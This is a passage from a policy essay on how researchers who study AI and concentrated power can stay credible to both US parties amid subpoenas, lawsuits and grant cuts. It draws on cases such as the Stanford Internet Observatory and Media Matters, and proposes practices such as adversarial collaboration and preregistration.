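| At least four criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | None | Political Wire |

None of the subpoenas that ICNL describes went to an AI safety group. Its tracker covers only selected investigations, but it suggests an increase, from 43 in 2023 and 2024 to at least 85 in 2025 and 2026. The most common legal ground was foreign influence.

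Of these inquiries, the House members' letter comes closest to AI safety. In it, the members discuss opposition to data centers and accuse groups linked to China. Nobody has accused Forethought of such links. But the members also ask whether organizations that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Some AI safety groups work on export controls, and a prosecutor who read the request broadly could ask about their foreign donors and staff. Senator Tom Cotton has asked the Justice Department for a similar investigation, according to ICNL.

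The IRS cases are harder to assess. The New York Times saw part of a memo about them and reported that they were part of a crackdown on left-wing groups, but the pages it saw did not identify the subjects. These could include an AI safety funder, though nothing public suggests it. Losing tax-exempt status would hurt these groups more than the proposed federal grant rules would, at least if they depend on private donations, as Forethought does.

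During its court fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had called for AI regulation, including Encode, which worked on California's AI safety law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project avoided handing over everything the company wanted, at least for a time. But when he tried to buy legal insurance afterward, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

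## Ways to stay credible to both parties, tested against the cases

Researchers who study AI and concentrated power can choose how they work, though not who attacks them. The people who came under attack after 2020 had worked in very different ways, so their cases roughly test the usual advice about staying credible.

| Target | Charge | Means of pressure | Outcome by December 2026 | What seems to have helped |
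|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Censorship on the government's behalf | Congressional subpoena, three lawsuits, threats | Lost its election team; courts dismissed *Hines v. Stamos* | Detailed records; a university that paid for lawyers |
| University of Washington center | The same | Congressional interviews, a lawsuit, threats | Kept its research program | Tenured professors; several funders |
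| CISA's election staff | Censorship; denying that fraud decided the 2020 election | Dismissals, budget cuts, an investigation of Chris Krebs | No election specialists left in their posts | Very little, though states paid for substitutes |
| Misinformation scholars with NSF grants | Work that others could use against free speech | Cancelled grants | Few gains in court | Lawsuits, mainly for scholars who lost grants under the DEI orders |
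| New York University ad study | Breaking Facebook's privacy rules | Closed accounts | Suspended several projects | Little, though Mozilla and an FTC official disputed Facebook's reasons |
| Media Matters | Misleading readers about ads on X; promoting a boycott | Lawsuits by X, state and federal investigations | Settled with the FTC; still fighting X in Texas | Court rulings against retaliation |
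| Global Disinformation Index | Promoting a boycott | FTC demand for records, visa ban on its head | Shrank from 22 staff to four | The FTC's withdrawal, which came too late to save its list |
| Noncitizen researchers | Censoring Americans | Visa bans, threats of deportation | A court suspended the policy; Imran Ahmed lost his own case | A lawsuit by an organization on its members' behalf |
| Nonprofits that lobbied for AI regulation | No formal charge | Subpoenas from OpenAI during its case against Musk | The Midas Project could not buy legal insurance | Resisting part of the demand, at least for a time |

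The table includes only people who were attacked, so it would omit any habit that kept a group from being attacked at all. The cases can show that a habit failed to stop an attack, or that it made one easier to survive. Experiments offer better evidence for two proposals, avoiding endorsements and working with critics. Much of the remaining advice is plausible but untested.

### No endorsements

A research group can refuse to endorse candidates or parties. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal. An endorsement would probably do more damage to trust in an institute that studies how presidents might abuse AI than to trust in a science journal, because the institute studies the conduct of people who run for office.

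The rule doesn't need to cover policy recommendations, because climate scientists in an earlier experiment lost little or no credibility by making them. A group could probably support a law requiring outside tests of military AI without doing itself the same harm, although that experiment was about climate, not AI.

It is harder to say how far the rule should extend. Campaign donations are public, so critics can look up what a group's staff and funders gave. The group could ask senior researchers not to donate to candidates while they write about officeholders, as some newsrooms ask of reporters. This would remove an easy criticism, but the researchers would give up a political freedom for a benefit that nobody has measured. None of the attacks in the table depended on an endorsement, so the rule may help a group keep its readers but is unlikely to prevent a subpoena.

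### Work with critics who expect a different result

In an adversarial collaboration, scholars who disagree design a study together. Before they collect data, they agree on the method and on what result would count against each side's position.

One such project might pair a researcher who thinks AI could let a president do without the civil service with a former official who doubts it. They could ask experienced civil servants to play the staff of an agency that has handed most of its casework to AI. They would give the agency an unlawful order, count how many people had to cooperate before it took effect, and then repeat the exercise without the AI. If the two numbers were about the same, the researcher would have to publish that.

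Mosleh's study of Twitter suspensions used part of this idea by including Republican laypeople's ratings of the news sites. Conservatives could have dismissed the ratings much more easily if they had come only from professional fact-checkers.

Research on political rumors also suggests that an unexpected messenger can help. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) describes experiments by the MIT political scientist Adam Berinsky on the 2009 rumor about "death panels" in President Obama's health care bill. People were more willing to reject the rumor when a Republican politician corrected it. A Republican had no obvious reason to defend Obama's bill, so the correction was harder to attribute to party loyalty.

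Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, apply a similar idea to AI. They warn against "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions on separate questions increasingly divide them into the same two opposed camps. With less sorting, there are more "surprising validators", people who can explain one group's views to another because they do not fit the stereotype of either. Their example is the quarrel between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear losing control of it. They list some questions that divide people in more complicated ways, including whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. Research on concentrated power could therefore be a good place to look for unlikely partners.

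A critic who only signs the finished report would look like a Republican hired for show. The critic needs real control over the study, which could come from a say in its design, separate funding and the right to publish a dissent. Even then, someone who thinks the whole field is a front for its donors has little reason to take part.

### Keep research apart from decisions about particular people

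The Election Integrity Partnership studied false stories and also reported posts to the companies that could remove them. AI researchers could end up in a similar double role if they found a government office using a model in an alarming way and urged the company to end the office's access, or if they sat on a panel that decides who may use a restricted model. A group could keep the two roles apart by studying systems and rules, and leaving decisions about a named official, customer or contract to companies, courts and inspectors general.

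The cases give mixed support to the proposal that researchers stay out of decisions, which was neither necessary for survival nor enough to ensure it. The New York University team reported nobody's posts and still lost its access to Facebook, while the University of Washington team helped report posts in 2020 and survived.

Researchers who don't recommend removing posts give critics less evidence to use against them. The critics' best evidence against the partnership came from tickets in which analysts had recommended that platforms remove posts. Avoiding such recommendations also keeps researchers clear of the Fifth Circuit's unsettled test for "significant encouragement".

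Researchers can work quickly without a private channel to a company. Hours before the presidential debate on September 10, 2024, Kate Starbird and about a dozen colleagues met at the University of Washington to plan their work for the night, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Rumor Clinic* (2024). That season they analyzed a rumor about illegal voters in Washington state, according to InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*. If a group publishes its analysis of a post, both the platform and the person who wrote the post can use the analysis.

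Publishing a finding immediately is sometimes dangerous. If researchers found a hidden loyalty in a model that an army was already using, announcing it could help someone exploit it. People who find flaws in software often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period. AI researchers could do the same, with a written rule on whom they tell first, and later publish a log of every warning.

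### Lawyers, records and support networks

The partnership's tickets helped the defendants in *Hines v. Stamos*, but they had also given the House Judiciary Committee its most embarrassing examples. A group that keeps no records avoids that embarrassment, but its staff may have to answer investigators from memory, and a false answer can be a crime.

Researchers can learn the legal rules before they need them. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Pocket Guide for Scientists* (2020) has chapters on open records laws, congressional investigations, civil subpoenas and threatening mail. The fund also gives free, confidential advice to scientists who face legal attacks over their work. The National Academies suggested that misinformation researchers might learn from climate scientists' experience, and AI researchers could do the same.

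A nonprofit may have to give Congress its communications and donor information. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, a left-wing group in New York, for contracts and communications with foreign entities and information about donors and grant recipients (Sundaram 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). The group's lawyers had objected that they could not tell whether the committee's questions were pertinent to its inquiry, an objection based on the Supreme Court case *Watkins v. United States*. The committee is the first to answer such an objection, and the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) replied that this one "misreads both the record and the applicable legal standard".

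An AI group could practice by checking whether it can find all its grant agreements and foreign correspondence within two weeks. It should also buy legal insurance before a dispute starts, since the Midas Project could not get any afterward. This is only one case, but insurance costs little compared with a lawsuit.

Several networks now help researchers under attack:

- The Researcher Support Consortium serves scholars in many fields and tries to make universities aware of attackers' common tactics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Protecting researchers from harassment is critical to preserve academic freedom*. Its tool kit advises universities to create a form for reporting intimidation and to set up a support team in advance, with staff from IT, communications and other departments, Inside Higher Ed reported.
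- Expert Voices Together offers one-to-one support in a crisis, according to the National Academies' *Resources for researchers and scholars under threat in the United States*.
- The Association of Internet Researchers publishes a guide for people whose work puts them at risk. AoIR's *Risky Research Guide* (2025) lists job loss, privacy violations and damage to reputation among the dangers, as well as harassment.

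Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, who has experienced harassment herself, told Inside Higher Ed that almost everyone interviewed about these campaigns found isolation the hardest part. She also told Nature (*Harassed?*, 2024) that universities have "the primary responsibility to act". That does little for small AI institutes with no university behind them, but they could share a lawyer and a security adviser, or ask their donors for a common legal fund like the one foundations set up for disinformation researchers.

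The evidence that lawyers matter is fairly strong, since nobody can fight a federal lawsuit without one. The evidence for support teams and reporting forms is weaker. The people who run these services have good reasons for recommending them, but the cases do not show whether researchers who had this help stayed in the field longer.

Job security has better support, at least from the comparison between Stanford and Washington. *Being Sensemakers*, the guide to rapid research that Tomson, Starbird and colleagues (2025) published for the Washington center, has a chapter called "Engaging Full-Time Staff Is Key". An institute that depends on people without tenure could give them contracts that outlast any single grant.

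### When the other party holds the subpoenas

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the midterms, so Republicans, who led the congressional investigations of misinformation researchers, will lose the power to issue subpoenas from either chamber in January 2027. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of* (2026) reported that Democrats intend to investigate Trump's business interests and his administration's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files, among other things. Robert Garcia, who will probably chair the House Oversight Committee, has told the targets to hire lawyers.

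Some of the inquiries will probably deal with AI and power. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), published a few days before the vote, lists military AI among the likely subjects. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Department and technology companies for their AI contracts and questioned the protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. In September three senior Democratic senators called for investigations of reported errors in AI-assisted military operations. Until now Democrats could request information and investigations but not compel them. After House Democrats wrote to AI companies in August, The Next Web reported that lawmakers of both parties had produced no hearing, subpoena or rule.

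Researchers who study concentrated power may soon receive friendly invitations to testify. They could learn a great deal from subpoenaed documents, but a group that helps only one party's investigators will look like part of their staff. To avoid that, it could offer both parties the same briefing, publish whatever it tells them, and decline to suggest whom to subpoena. If it applauds when a Democratic chair demands a conservative group's donor list, it will have little ground to object when a Republican demands its own.

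Republicans will still control the Justice Department, the IRS and the other federal agencies. In April, before the midterms, Morrison Foerster noted that Republican investigations of nonprofits and universities were expanding. Democrats have also asked a university for records about a proposed settlement with the Trump administration. For the next two years, an AI institute could receive demands from both parties at once.

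### A test that any administration could fail

Forethought's research on coups describes dangers that could come from any head of state or company leader. Staying that general is harder when a researcher writes about current events. Suppose a researcher writes, "President Trump is building an AI workforce that will obey him instead of the law." Many of Trump's supporters would stop reading, and many of his opponents would agree before seeing any evidence. The sentence also makes a claim about his intentions, which are hard to prove, and it would be out of date once he left office.

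The researcher could turn it into a test. An administration fails if any agency lets an AI system make decisions that affect people's rights, or give orders to armed forces, and at least one of these statements is true:

1. The system's instructions do not rank the law above orders from the president and other officials.
2. One official can change those instructions without leaving a record that Congress or an inspector general can read.
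3. Nobody outside the agency has checked whether the system refuses unlawful orders.

A Democratic administration could fail the test as easily as a Republican one. A Republican president might order an immigration agency's AI system to ignore a court ruling, and a Democratic president might order the tax agency's system to pick out conservative nonprofits for audits. With small changes, the test also works for a company whose chief executive can secretly alter its models.

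Real examples, where they exist, are better than invented ones. Biden's White House pressed Facebook over COVID posts, and Trump's Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Both cases raise the question of when officials may use the government's power to change a company's rules. A fair comparison would not treat them as equally serious, since the White House hinted at consequences while the Pentagon imposed one. It would also include the Pentagon's side of the dispute.

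The general test loses some precision. One administration could fail the second part because an agency installed its software in a hurry, then fix the problem within a month. Another could fail because it fired the inspector general who asked for the records. Both would get the same mark, although the second failure is far more alarming. A leader who plans to seize power could also pass on paper and then ignore the rules. Readers cannot learn from the test whether this president is more dangerous than the last one, which may be what they most need to know.

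Researchers can recover part of what a general standard leaves out by publishing the facts behind each result, with names. They can still write that the Trump administration failed the standard and describe how, but they must be ready to write the same about the next administration if it fails too.

The cases offer little evidence that this would reduce attacks. The Election Integrity Partnership invited reports from both national parties, and Republicans attacked it anyway. Pew's polls offer some support, since Democrats most favored government action against false information when Biden was president. If people judge a power partly by who holds it, a conservative may take a warning about AI more seriously when picturing a Democrat in office. This inference is plausible, but Pew asked a different question.

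### Standards fixed before the results

A scholar who preregisters a study posts its question, method and scoring rules in a public, dated record before collecting data. This makes it harder to adjust the rules later until the results look right.

For example, a team might test whether an AI model helps officials gain unlawful power. It writes 200 requests, each in two versions that differ only in the president's party. Before running them, the team publishes the requests, defines what counts as a refusal, and announces that it will report a gap of more than five percentage points in refusal rates as unequal treatment. If the model refuses 92 percent of the requests about a Republican and 84 percent of those about a Democrat, the team has to report unequal treatment and cannot decide afterwards that only a gap of ten points matters.

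Misinformation research never settled on a definition of its subject, and its experience shows why defining one is worthwhile. The National Academies wrote that shared definitions help to establish "a legitimate basis for intervention". The Washington center has since written guidelines, attached to *Being Sensemakers*, on what it will and will not study.

But publishing a rule early doesn't stop it from being slanted. A team could choose 200 requests that resemble things only one party has tried. Critics therefore need to help write the rules.

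Preregistration also fits some questions in this field better than others, since nobody can collect data on AI coups that have not happened. Researchers could instead publish a list of warning signs now, along with the developments that would make them less worried, and check both lists in 2028. This would at least answer the charge that they find a threat whatever happens, though suspicious readers might not give them credit for it.

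### Funders who disagree with one another

Having several donors offers little protection if they all think alike. A critic of effective altruism would count Forethought's two named backers, Coefficient Giving and Longview, as a single source of money. A more convincing list might include a university, a conservative foundation and a few hundred small donors. The group would publish how much each donor gave and on what terms, including that no donor can edit or delay its findings.

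When a group discloses its donors, reporters have less to uncover. Crozier put "independent" in quotation marks in a headline about groups with ties to Anthropic's allies. That kind of story works best when a group has advertised its independence and left reporters to find the donors. The Global Disinformation Index gave its critics such a story when it took funders' names off its website. Secrecy may not last anyway, since the People's Forum subpoena covered donors, and the Office of Rep. Gooden asked the Justice Department in a July letter to check whether nonprofits are hiding foreign influence on technology policy.

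The Washington center's experience provides some evidence that the proposal helps an organization survive, but much weaker evidence that it wins trust.

Donors can also influence research without changing the findings. The National Academies observed that funders' requests for proposals had steered misinformation research toward changing individuals' behavior, which left gaps in what scholars know about communities and platforms. Similarly, donors who made their money in technology might fund research on presidents and overlook research on technology donors.

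One remedy is for funders to let someone else choose the projects. When researchers apply for Meta's data, a consortium based at the University of Michigan evaluates the applications, so the company cannot veto a study that might embarrass it. Donors who fund AI research could give their money to a similar body. It would need members from both parties, and some donors would refuse to give up that much control.

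### When one party is the greater threat

The most serious objection to this advice is that it could make researchers timid or misleading. If one party's leaders are doing more to concentrate power, a group that blames both parties equally will misinform its readers.

Suppose researchers find five cases in which officials weakened controls on military AI, four of them under the same party. A fair report describes all five and explains how the team searched for them. A report with two examples from each side would look more balanced but be less accurate. The study of notes on X showed that a lopsided finding can hold up when people who usually disagree judge it.

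The other way to fail is to stay silent, as health officials did when they dropped communication research in 2023. A group that studies AI and power would be most tempted to stay silent when a president was actually abusing AI, because that president would also control the agencies that could investigate the group.

The party in power will always attract more attention, since it runs the government's AI systems. Researchers can answer the charge of bias by applying the same scrutiny when the other party takes the White House. Groups that began this work under Trump do not yet have such a record, but they can apply their tests to the Biden years now and publish the results. Those results will probably differ between the two administrations.

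### Will the subject turn partisan anyway?

Good conduct did not save Krebs or the Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, while Media Matters, which campaigns openly, won its main dispute with the FTC. Courts protect both partisan speech and careful research, so a reputation for fairness adds little legal safety. It can still help a group persuade people who have not yet taken a side.

Some people go further and argue that any issue with enough public attention turns partisan, however politely researchers behave. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, offers some support for this. In their account, a small circle of officials, experts and interest groups can manage an issue for years with only minor changes, until a crisis or a new way of describing the problem brings it into wider politics, where policy can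 change suddenly. Something similar happened to election security in 2020, when the president began disputing the result.

If public attention is the danger, researchers could try to delay it by working quietly with legislators while few voters care. It is too late to do this for AI in general. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported in October that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. But a narrow question, such as who may change a military system's instructions, could stay obscure long enough for both parties to agree on an answer.

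Voters have not yet settled on which party would handle AI better. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage and that nearly two thirds of voters wanted regulation. Voters in both parties are concerned about AI's effect on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

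Others would welcome the attention and build a coalition broad enough to survive it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates have talked mostly to one another and should join people who worry about jobs, children and data centers. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll the article cites. Concentrated power may be easier to explain than extinction. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, told Transformer that the underlying problem was "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" gathering power in their companies.

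The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement could drop the most serious risks in favor of whatever draws a crowd. He also fears that a badly run movement would ruin the field's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI one way or another and will listen to whoever is organized. They could both be right if advocates build the coalition and different people do the research, publishing findings that the coalition may not like. McCoy's language about billionaires would also have to appeal to conservatives, who might prefer to hear about censorship or surveillance.

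Politicization among voters can also ease. In Pew's polls, the gap between the parties in support for government action against false information shrank by about half between 2023 and 2025. As far as anyone can tell, researchers had little to do with that, but it suggests that a field that loses one party's voters may be able to win some of them back if it still has researchers when opinion shifts.
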